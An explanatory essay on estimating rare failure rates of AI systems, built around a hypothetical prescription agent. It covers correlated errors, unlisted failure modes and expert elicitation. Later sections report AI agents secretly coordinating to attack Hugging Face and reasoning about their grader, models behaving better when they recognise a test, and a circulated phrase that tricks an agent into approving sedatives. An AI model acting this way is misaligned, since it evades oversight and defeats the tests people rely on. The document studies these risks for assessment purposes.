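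Eckhardt and Lee also worked through milder cases. In one, an average version fails on 0.02% of inputs, and at most 10% of programmers get any given input wrong. Voting among five versions cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas it would cut it by more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. Getting the failure rate below 10^−9 takes 17 versions, instead of the five needed under independence. If more than half of programmers get an input wrong, adding versions makes the vote on that input more likely to be wrong. These cases were hypothetical, because nobody had yet measured how θ varies in practice.

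### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1986 Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To be accepted, each version had to pass 200 random test cases, which were different for each student so that they wouldn't filter out the same faults from every version. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from a trusted reference program's.

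Six of the individual versions never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the versions failed independently, about 127 joint failures would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed for 99% confidence.

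About half of the faults affected more than one version, often across the two universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. That mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. If the two versions failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be less than 0.01.

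Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed a casual process with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions were at least as reliable as those in any of the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested independence statistically in any of their experiments. In a later NASA experiment, a team that included one of the critics tested independence using 20 versions, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and also rejected it.

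Better development may still reduce shared faults, as the critics argued, but they had no controlled comparison to show it. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this one program, not that N-version programming is useless. In their data, single versions failed on average about 700 times per million inputs, while votes among three versions failed on average about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once per million. Voting therefore reduced failures roughly seventeenfold, but an assessor who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failure rate by a factor of about 40.

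### Correlated errors among AI models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. More than half of those 48 then handled a million inputs without a failure. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Among the 17 Rust programs, there were 419 such inputs, when about five would be expected. Using a different language often made no difference, since of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains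 them.

A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. Most of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so voting produced only about a quarter fewer failures than they did. The worst trios still failed 419 times. Voting corrected mistakes that only one program in a trio made, but not those that two or more shared.

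Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In another set of results, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement probably reflects the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. But more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy, and harder questions explained little of it.

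This matters for any system in which one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and each grader overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. If the clinics replaced their interaction checker with a second language model, β might still be high even if they chose a more accurate one.

Consulting more models may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote counts weak and strong models equally, which may explain part of the gap. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions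 had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the design-effect formula for clustered tests, averaging three forecasts with that correlation is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent ones.

All of these studies measured errors common enough to count. None gives a β for a failure as rare as a dangerous renewal, and that β could be higher or lower.

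Research on multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents share a task, has so far listed the ways these systems fail more than it has measured how often they fail. Cemri and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), found 14 failure modes in seven such systems. In one breakdown, about 42% of failures came from how the system was specified and designed, 37% from misalignment between agents (for example, when one agent doesn't pass on information another needs) and the rest from poor checking of the results. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same scheme to failures in its own system and found similar shares of 44%, 32% and 24%.

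Those percentages divide up the failures without showing how often the systems fail. Misalignment could account for 37% of failures whether one task in ten failed or one in 10,000. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) explicitly limits its claims to which failures occur. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't supply a rate either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an engineer can't use the scheme to predict which failures a particular design will have. An assessor can use these lists to decide what to put in a fault tree, but has to find the probabilities elsewhere.

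### More links than anyone can measure

A model with n uncertain parameters, such as the failure rates of n components, has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parameters that might depend on each other. Five parameters have 10 pairs, and ten have 45. Three or more components can also fail together, so ten components have 1,013 possible combinations of two or more failures. A Bayesian network can represent these links explicitly, but someone still has to supply the conditional probabilities.

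Even for one pair of components, the correlation between failures is hard to measure when failures are rare, and a tiny correlation can greatly increase the chance that both fail. If two components each fail once in 1,000 requests and their failures are independent, both fail on one request in a million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises this to 11 in a million. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the link, because the chance of a joint failure varies from input to input.

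Butler and Finelli showed why testing can't establish whether versions fail independently when the system must be very reliable. In a vote among three versions, the system fails whenever any two fail together, so each pair's joint failure rate must be lower than the target for the whole system. Measuring that rate therefore takes as much testing as measuring the system directly. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts a joint failure once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as high, testers could run the system for 100 years and would probably still see no joint failure. They might then wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

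The same applies to the prescription agent and its checker. Without evidence about β, the number of dangerous renewals that get through could be anywhere from 0 to 300 a year. The assessor can narrow that range by studying how the two components work, for example by listing the data sources, models and software they share, and concentrating tests on those. That takes judgement, but it is more practical than measuring every possible link.

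### Components that differ in kind

The voting results from both program experiments support the view that redundancy still helps. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making AI systems reliable through redundancy and consensus among agents instead of better individual agents. If failures are independent, five agents that each fail on 5% of tasks would produce a failed majority on only about 0.12% of them. But if all five fail on the same 1% of tasks for the same reason, adding similar agents can't bring the failure rate below 1%.

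A better version of the reply is that the components should differ in kind, so that they find different inputs hard. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the chances that components A and B fail on input x, and p_A and p_B are their average failure rates, then

P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both components, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the earlier example, both versions had trouble with the same 1% of inputs. If each had trouble with a different 1%, they would fail together on about one input in a million, which is 26 times less often than if their failures were independent. A designer can therefore do better than independence, though such a neat separation is probably rare.

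Engineers have long had good reasons to expect physical failures in hardware to be nearly independent. Butler and Finelli mention separate housings, separate power supplies and electrical isolation. These measures don't prevent a shared design mistake, and neither does using a different brand of language model if it was trained on much the same text. For the prescription agent, a more promising checker would be a fixed table of drug interactions applied to the pharmacies' own dispensing records. It could still share some failures with the agent, such as when a medicine is missing from both the agent's records and the pharmacies', but it wouldn't misread a sentence as a language model might.

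The probability of failure also depends on what the system does when its components disagree. In the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Knight and Leveson describe both designs. Neither design requires working out which program is right, so a failure goes unnoticed only if both programs make the same mistake.

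The clinics have a similar safe option, because the agent can pass any disputed renewal to a doctor. The Colombian law test suggests how much this could reduce errors. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6% of them, whereas the majority was wrong on 15.7%. Doctors would receive a great many referrals, though, and would have to resolve them correctly.

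A risk estimate should therefore give redundancy only as much credit as the evidence about shared failures supports. Suppose the clinics switched to the checker with dispensing records, and targeted tests showed that the share of the agent's failures that the checker misses for a shared reason had fallen from 10% to 1%. With the agent's failure rate still at its upper bound, about six dangerous renewals a year would get through instead of 33. To meet the clinics' target with that checker, the agent's own failure rate could be no more than 5 × 10^−6, which would take about 600,000 tests without a failure to show. An assessor who assumed independence would have asked for only half as many.

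## Failure modes nobody listed and conditions tests do not reproduce

A risk calculation can account for shared failures correctly and still give an estimate that is far too low, because it covers only the failures somebody listed. Tests don't need such a list, but they show only what happens under the conditions testers reproduce.

### Completeness uncertainty

When failures are rare, the total failure rate is roughly a sum:

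p ≈ p(listed) + p(unlisted)

A fault tree estimates only the first term. Suppose the clinics' tree covers overlooked interactions and misread doses, and predicts three dangerous renewals a year. Nobody has considered that the agent might open the record of another patient with the same name. If this causes a dangerous renewal once in 100,000 requests, and the checker lets it through because it reads the same wrong record, the true total is 13 a year. Better data on interactions and doses would make the estimate of three more precise without moving it closer to 13. Tests of the whole system could reveal the mistake, but if the vendor gave every test patient a unique name, the agent could handle 30 million test requests without ever confusing two patients.

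Engineers call this completeness uncertainty. Leaving out a failure mode can only lower the total, so the calculation tends to understate the risk unless the analyst has been pessimistic elsewhere. Guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, separates omissions that analysts know about, such as earthquakes or accidents while the reactor is shut down, from those they don't. For a known omission, the analyst can do a bounding analysis, which replaces the missing part with a pessimistic figure. If 20 renewals a year reach the prescription agent by fax and nobody has studied them, the assessor can assume that all 20 go wrong. That is far above the clinics' target of one dangerous renewal in ten years, so the clinics would probably send faxed renewals to a doctor instead. Analysts can't bound an omission they haven't noticed, and the NRC leaves those to other methods, such as safety margins.

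Industries with long accident records give some idea of how large the unlisted part of the risk can be. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates that just before the Challenger accident, the risk of losing a Space Shuttle crew was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time. Both risks in that comparison come from a model that engineers built after the later Columbia accident, so they depend on hindsight and on that model being right.

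A 1975 study predicted that a US reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. Worldwide, there were three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk. Three Mile Island became a meltdown mainly because of inadequate control-room instruments, and Chernobyl began with operator errors that risk analyses of the time didn't cover. One accident in 15,000 years is close to the prediction, so the study may have been about right on the risks it included. Three accidents are not many, but if the predicted rate had been correct, the chance of three or more would have been only about 4%. The comparison is also imperfect because the prediction was for US reactors and two of the accidents happened elsewhere.

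The ratio of total risk to known risk varied more among rockets. Early in the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz programme, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, the total risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Delta rocket, the two were about equal, because failures of the older rocket it came from had already exposed most of the unforeseen problems. These ratios come mostly from spaceflight, so an assessor can't correct an AI system's estimated risk by multiplying it by five. But they do show that the risk from unlisted failure modes can be larger than all the risk in the calculation.

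### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984, after studying Three Mile Island, that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Small failures can then combine into a disaster before the operators understand what is happening. Perrow called these "normal accidents" and thought society should redesign or even abandon some of the technologies that produce them.

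Extra safeguards can make this worse, because they add new interactions and people may rely on them too much. A doctor who knows the prescription agent has a checker may read the agent's approvals less carefully. Loosening the coupling may help more. If pharmacies held each approved renewal for a day before dispensing it, staff would have time to notice a faulty database update.

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who ran the 27-program experiment with Knight, argues that an accident can happen without any component failing. In her account, safety is a problem of control, and accidents happen when nothing enforces a limit that the whole system must stay within. Suppose the hospital sends its medication changes to the clinics every night. The agent reads the current record, and the checker compares the medicines listed there. A patient who leaves hospital at noon with a new drug and requests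 a renewal at three o'clock could get one that is dangerous to take with the new drug, because the record doesn't list that drug yet. The system would have failed even though every part met its specification, so a fault tree built only from component failures would give this event a probability of zero.

Benjamin and colleagues mention a similar real case. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation's software used metric units while another organisation entered thruster data in imperial units, a mismatch that could cause the loss without any part of the spacecraft breaking.

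Researchers who study high-reliability organisations argue that Perrow underrates good management. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, yet they have few serious accidents for the amount of traffic they handle. Benjamin and colleagues credit Admiral Rickover, who led the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, with the main principles of such organisations, which include a commitment to safety from top management, backup people as well as backup equipment, and learning from experience. They think these principles counter the dangers Perrow described.

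The record of these organisations is good evidence that complexity does not make frequent accidents unavoidable. It is weaker evidence that others can copy them, because researchers chose to study them for their good records. Their staff also practise constantly on equipment that changes slowly, whereas the clinics might get a new version of the prescription agent every month.

Perrow's thesis is also difficult to test. There is no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, and almost any system looks complex once an investigator has traced how it failed. A supporter can also attribute a long run without accidents to luck. The rocket data seem to fit Perrow, since the design with the most familiar technology had the fewest surprises, but the programmes also differed in time pressure and management. Even if the thesis is right, it doesn't give a failure rate, because accidents that are certain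 to happen eventually could happen once a year or once in 10,000 years.

Once someone has thought of the afternoon renewal, an analyst can add "record is out of date" to the fault tree and estimate its probability. Leveson's account is therefore most useful for finding what a tree lacks, and the assessor still has to get the probabilities elsewhere.

### Searching for missing failure modes

Several methods are meant to find missing failure modes by prompting a team with questions it might not think to ask. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, the team goes through a process one part at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to each part. In Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team first names the losses it wants to prevent and draws a diagram of who or what controls what. It then asks how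 each control action could be dangerous if it is missing, taken when it shouldn't be, too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued too long. Finally, the team looks for reasons why that might happen. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes STPA among the classical methods it adapts to AI.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system's characteristics, which it calls aspects. These include the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances, meaning what its tools and surroundings allow it to do. The assessor goes through the aspects, alone and in combination, and traces how each could lead to harm. The method uses aspects instead of a list of parts because engineers can break a power grid into generators and transformers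 with known failure rates, but can't easily do the same to a neural network.

| Method | Example of a prompt | Failure it might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | "Other than", applied to the patient's record | The agent opens the record of someone with the same name |
| STPA | The agent approves a renewal too early | The hospital's changes haven't arrived yet |
| Aspect-based search | The agent can send messages to patients | It advises a patient to change a dose |

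It is much less clear how many more real failure modes these methods find. Advocates of STPA have published comparisons in which it found hazards that fault trees or FMEA had missed. But the teams compared can differ in skill and time spent, and a longer list may contain more trivial hazards. An aspect-based search has the same difficulty, since its taxonomy can prompt an assessor to look in more places but can't show that nothing was missed. A fairer test would compare each method's list with what later went wrong. When Shebl's group did this for FMEA, both hospital teams had left out the failure that staff reported most often.

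Two teams that work separately can roughly estimate how many failure modes they have both missed. If one finds 20 failure modes, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's list. If it also found half of all failure modes, the total is 30. The teams have listed 25 between them, so about 5 are missing. This assumes that all failure modes are equally easy to find. But some are hard for everyone to think of, just as some inputs were hard for every programmer in Eckhardt and Lee's model, so the true number missing is probably higher.

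### When tests differ from real use

A vendor can test for failures that nobody has listed, but only under conditions that the tests include. Suppose a share w of real requests is of a kind that never appears in the tests. After n clean tests that represent all the other requests, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is

(1 − w) · 3/n + w

because the agent might fail on every request of the missing kind. If w is 0.1%, that allows about 1,000 dangerous renewals a year, and going from 10,000 tests to 30 million lowers the total only from 1,300 to 1,000. The agent will probably not fail on all of these requests, but the assessor's reason for believing so has to come from somewhere other than the tests.

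The missing share can grow after release. A new clinic may have patients who write in another language. The vendor may give the agent a new tool, such as one for changing a dose, which allows failures that no earlier test could have produced. An update can change the model itself. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modern AI to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. Touzet and colleagues doubt that observing a model in the laboratory can show for certain how it will behave in other environments or interact with its users.

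People who want the agent to fail change their requests according to what works. Suppose a phrase makes the agent approve a sedative it should refuse, and patients would use that phrase by chance once in ten million requests. Then somebody posts it online and 500 people use it within a year. The failure rate rises from 10^−7 to 5 × 10^−4, although the agent hasn't changed. A random sample of last year's requests can't predict this increase. For deliberate misuse, the assessor should ask how much effort it takes to find such a phrase and how quickly the clinics would notice.

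### Modelling the conditions of use

Assessors can sometimes correct for the difference between tests and real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A test on 900 cats and 100 dogs puts its accuracy at 94%, but weighting the two rates by Germany's ratio of roughly four cats to three dogs gives the true figure of 90.7%.

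Real conditions involve many more categories, which are often related. Suppose 10% of the prescription agent's requests come from patients who recently left hospital, and 10% involve incomplete records. If the two are independent, 1% of requests have both problems. If all the incomplete records belong to recent hospital patients, 10% of requests have both. An agent that has trouble only with that combination would then fail ten times as often as it would if the two were independent.

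Wiesbrock proposes a way to build such models without entering a probability for every combination. The modeller lists the objects and conditions the system can meet, states how common each one is on its own, and adds rules for how they depend on each other (for example, summer days are usually warmer than winter days). Algorithms then compute a full probability distribution and draw test cases from it. The main example is automatic train operation, where a system has to detect obstacles on the track. The same distribution would also supply the real-world probabilities needed for importance sampling.

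This is harder for a system that reads free text. Two requests can belong to the same category and still have very different chances of failure, as Angell's group found with reworded requests. A modeller can also leave out a condition, such as two patients with the same name, just as an analyst can leave out a failure mode.

Missing conditions are easier to look for than missing failures because they turn up in ordinary use even when nothing goes wrong. The clinics could take a random sample of 10,000 real requests and check whether each one fits a category in the model. If all fit, the rule of three gives an upper bound on w of 3 × 10^−4. That bound still allows 300 dangerous renewals a year in the worst case, so the check can reveal a poor model much more easily than it can show that a model is good.

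### Models that recognise a test

A test can match real requests perfectly and still mislead if the model can tell that it is a test. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Suppose the prescription agent recognises a test with probability r and never approves a dangerous renewal when it does. When it doesn't recognise the test, it behaves as it would with real patients and fails at rate q. Its failure rate in tests is then (1 − r)q, so after n clean tests the upper bound on q is

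3/((1 − r)n)

With 10,000 tests and an r of 99%, the bound is 3%, or 30,000 dangerous renewals a year instead of 300. If the agent recognises every test, a clean result provides no evidence about q. Tests could also overestimate the failure rate, since a model that treats a test as a game without consequences might take risks it would avoid in real use.

The assessor therefore needs an estimate of r, which is hard to get. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning gives only a minimum, because the model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Asking the model to sort test requests from real ones measures whether it can tell them apart, but not whether this affects what it does. Running the same requests with and without signs of a test, such as obviously invented patient names, and comparing the failure rates is more informative. But for rare failures, this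 comparison needs as many runs as any other estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues report that red teams also increasingly struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found ways to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with another research group, Redwood Research. Both relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Those agents made errors, so the report's account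 is less certain than a manual reading of a simpler incident would be.

METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. An estimate based on separate runs would miss this. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. A single agent makes all three with a probability of one in a million. Among 1,000 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.1%. But if the agents share what they find, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery, and its chance of success is

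(1 − 0.99^1000)³ ≈ 99.99%

The estimate for a single agent was correct, but the assumption that the agents would stay separate was wrong. The same lack of separation lets a common cause make several components fail at once.

The incident is also hard to turn into a failure rate. If each run counts separately, 700 participants among tens of thousands of agents is a rate of a few per cent at most. If the whole set of agents counts as one trial, the rate is one failure in one trial. Neither figure would predict how often OpenAI's customers will see something similar, because the conditions were unusual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. A vendor who tests the prescription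 agent only on requests with a correct answer would therefore learn little about what it does when it can't finish a task, such as when it can't open a patient's record.

In this case, the tests probably overstated the risk of ordinary use. OpenAI reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI measured this itself, after the incident, on the same set of hacking tasks. The result is encouraging for ChatGPT users, but it doesn't apply to models that a company runs internally without those protections.

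The agents' behaviour also depended on what they believed about the test. Many already had the answer but wrongly thought the grader would check how they had obtained it, and OpenAI writes that this often led them to continue the attack. This is clear evidence that models reason about how people will grade them, but it doesn't give a value for r, the chance of recognising a test that resembles real use.

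It is debatable whether anyone could have listed this failure in advance. One of the investigators wrote a post called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But Wisakanto and colleagues had already named harmful coordination between AI systems as a hazard in 2025, and *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* argues that the attack needed no jump in hacking ability beyond that of known models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed and failed to act on several warnings that were more specific. In late May, a team inside the company had seen agents leaving messages for each other, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. By then the failure was closer to a known omission than an unknown one, and a high-reliability organisation might have caught it.

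Anyone who tests many copies of an agent at once has to check whether the copies can affect each other. If a thousand copies of the prescription agent can all read and write the same notes, and they run 30 million tests in a week without a failure, the results may still be strong evidence about failures that one copy makes on its own. But the whole week counts as only one test of the group for failures that spread from copy to copy. After one clean test, the 95% upper bound on the chance of such a failure in another week is 95%.

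## Using expert judgement and risk models where data are missing

Assessors sometimes need to estimate how likely a failure is even though it has never happened in tests or in real use. They usually split the path to harm into parts, use data for the parts that have any, and ask experts to estimate the rest. A risk model then combines the data and expert estimates to estimate the overall likelihood.

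Suppose the clinics worry that people will trick the prescription agent into renewing sedatives they should no longer take. The clinics know of no such case, and all their test requests are modelled on honest patients, so a clean test result doesn't help them estimate this risk.

### From a scenario to a range

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method developed mainly for crimes that AI could make easier. The assessor begins by choosing scenarios. For cybercrime, there were 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, so the researchers kept a small set of plausible and varied ones. The assessor then splits each scenario into how often somebody starts the sequence of events, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much harm follows. For deliberate misuse, the assessor also separates the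 number of people who try from the number of attempts each makes, because AI can affect the two differently.

Next, they use past cases and statistics to estimate a baseline, which is the risk without AI, and have an expert review it. For the clinics, the baseline would be how often people already trick doctors and receptionists into renewing sedatives.

To estimate what AI adds, the assessor chooses benchmarks and asks experts to translate scores on them into the quantities in the risk model. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had an AI model that could solve one particular coding task but nothing harder. Experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so the assessor can later get an estimate for a new AI model from its score. This translation relies almost entirely on judgement because there is hardly any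 direct evidence linking benchmark scores to real crime.

The last step is to combine the answers. The clinics are assessing one particular agent, so their experts can skip the benchmarks and estimate four quantities directly:

| Quantity | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | 17 | 50 | 150 |
| Attempts per person | 1.3 | 4 | 12 |
| Chance that the agent approves | 1.7% | 5% | 15% |
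| Chance that the checker then misses it | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |

The best guesses multiply to one dangerous renewal a year. Multiplying all the low figures gives one in 81 years, and multiplying all the high figures gives 81 a year, but all four guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation takes this into account. It draws a random value for each quantity from a distribution fitted to the experts' figures, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If each quantity has a lognormal distribution with 90% of its plausible values inside the range in the table, and the errors are independent, then 90% of the results lie between 0.11 and 9 a year. The average is 2.4, well above the best guess, because a few very high results raise it.

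If one optimistic expert supplied all four figures, the errors would probably be linked, and the true range could be nearly as wide as 1/81 to 81. To account for this, Murray and colleagues choose one expert at random for each draw, with equal probability, and use all of that expert's figures, so that an optimist's figures are never mixed with a pessimist's.

The resulting range covers uncertainty about averages, within the scenarios and steps that the assessor chose. It does not include random variation from year to year. Murray's group also warns that the method probably underestimates the total when losses are heavy-tailed, and recommends modelling extreme losses separately.

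### Questioning and scoring experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine experts' numerical judgements. In the Delphi method, experts first answer alone, then see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, then revise their own. Answering alone keeps the first or most senior speaker from setting the figure for everyone. Murray's group uses a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which the experts also discuss their first answers as a group. For each quantity, every expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Asking experts to state their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people asked for a 90% range tend to give one that is too narrow.

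A discussion can produce agreement without making anyone more accurate. Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, therefore tests the experts on questions whose answers the assessor already knows. For each question, an expert gives three figures: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If sᵢ is the share that actually falls in interval i, pᵢ is the expected share and N is the number of questions, the assessor calculates

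2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose two pharmacists each answer ten such questions. The first pharmacist's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. The second's contain 2, 3, 2 and 3, so half the true values fall outside the range that should contain 90% of them, and the score is 0.014. Cooke's method multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if the second pharmacist's information score were twice the first's, the first would get 97% of the weight. Assessors often drop experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off such as 0.05, which would leave the second pharmacist with no weight.

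The weights are useful only if the test questions call for the same knowledge as the real ones. The clinics could ask how many patients requested an early renewal last year, or how often pharmacists queried a sedative prescription. Someone who estimates these well probably has some feel for how many people would try to trick the agent. It is much harder to find questions with known answers that test whether someone can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. Statisticians still disagree about how much the weighting improves estimates on questions outside the test set.

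### How far experts disagree

Forecasts can differ greatly. In a project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, one group put the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.001 and another put it at 0.25, 250 times as high. The ordinary average of the two is about 0.13, but the geometric mean, which averages them on a logarithmic scale, is 0.016. The choice of averaging method changes the answer eightfold, and neither group would accept either average. An assessor who reports only an average hides the project's most important finding, that the two groups disagree about how the world works.

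Experts don't always know when to be unsure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports nine cybersecurity experts' estimates for one kind of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. But the correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. This suggests that some experts' ranges contained little information about how far to trust their estimates, though it doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave identical answers for AI models of very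 different ability.

The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. That may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, whereas the number of attackers has no such limit.

### The results for cyberattacks

The same study applied the six-step method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, the researchers estimated the expected damage per year without AI, with the best AI models of late 2025, and with a hypothetical model that could reliably solve all the study's benchmark tasks. Expected damage was higher with the 2025 models than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it generally rose further with the hypothetical model. The ranges around the estimates also widened in almost every scenario as the AI became more capable.

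Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Their average total was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, so the average alone is a poor guide to what the experts thought most likely.

Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The AI models they treated as the state of the art are about a year old, which is a long time in this field.

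In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the risk. Language models supplied the estimates for both, and some of their reasoning was plausible: an AI tool that makes mistakes could slow down a skilled attacker. But the researchers think the drop also came from the shape of the ranges. For quantities without a natural upper limit, they fitted a distribution whose average is

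μ = (a + 4m + b)/6

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. If the most likely number of attackers is 50 and the limits are 10 and 400, the average is about 102. If a language model keeps the 50 but narrows the limits to 30 and 70, the average drops to 50. The estimated risk is then halved, although nobody has given a reason to expect fewer attackers.

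### Language models as substitute experts

Researchers use language models in place of human experts because human experts are scarce and slow. The ransomware scenario had ten quantities to estimate at each of five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. Murray's group approached 43 people and nine agreed. For the other eight scenarios, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values.

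For the ransomware scenario, which has both kinds of estimate, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, if the estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. In the actual results, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the language model's.

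The five simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. This could be genuine agreement, or it could be because all five were the same model, which would give them the same blind spots. The model sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though its instructions said this AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

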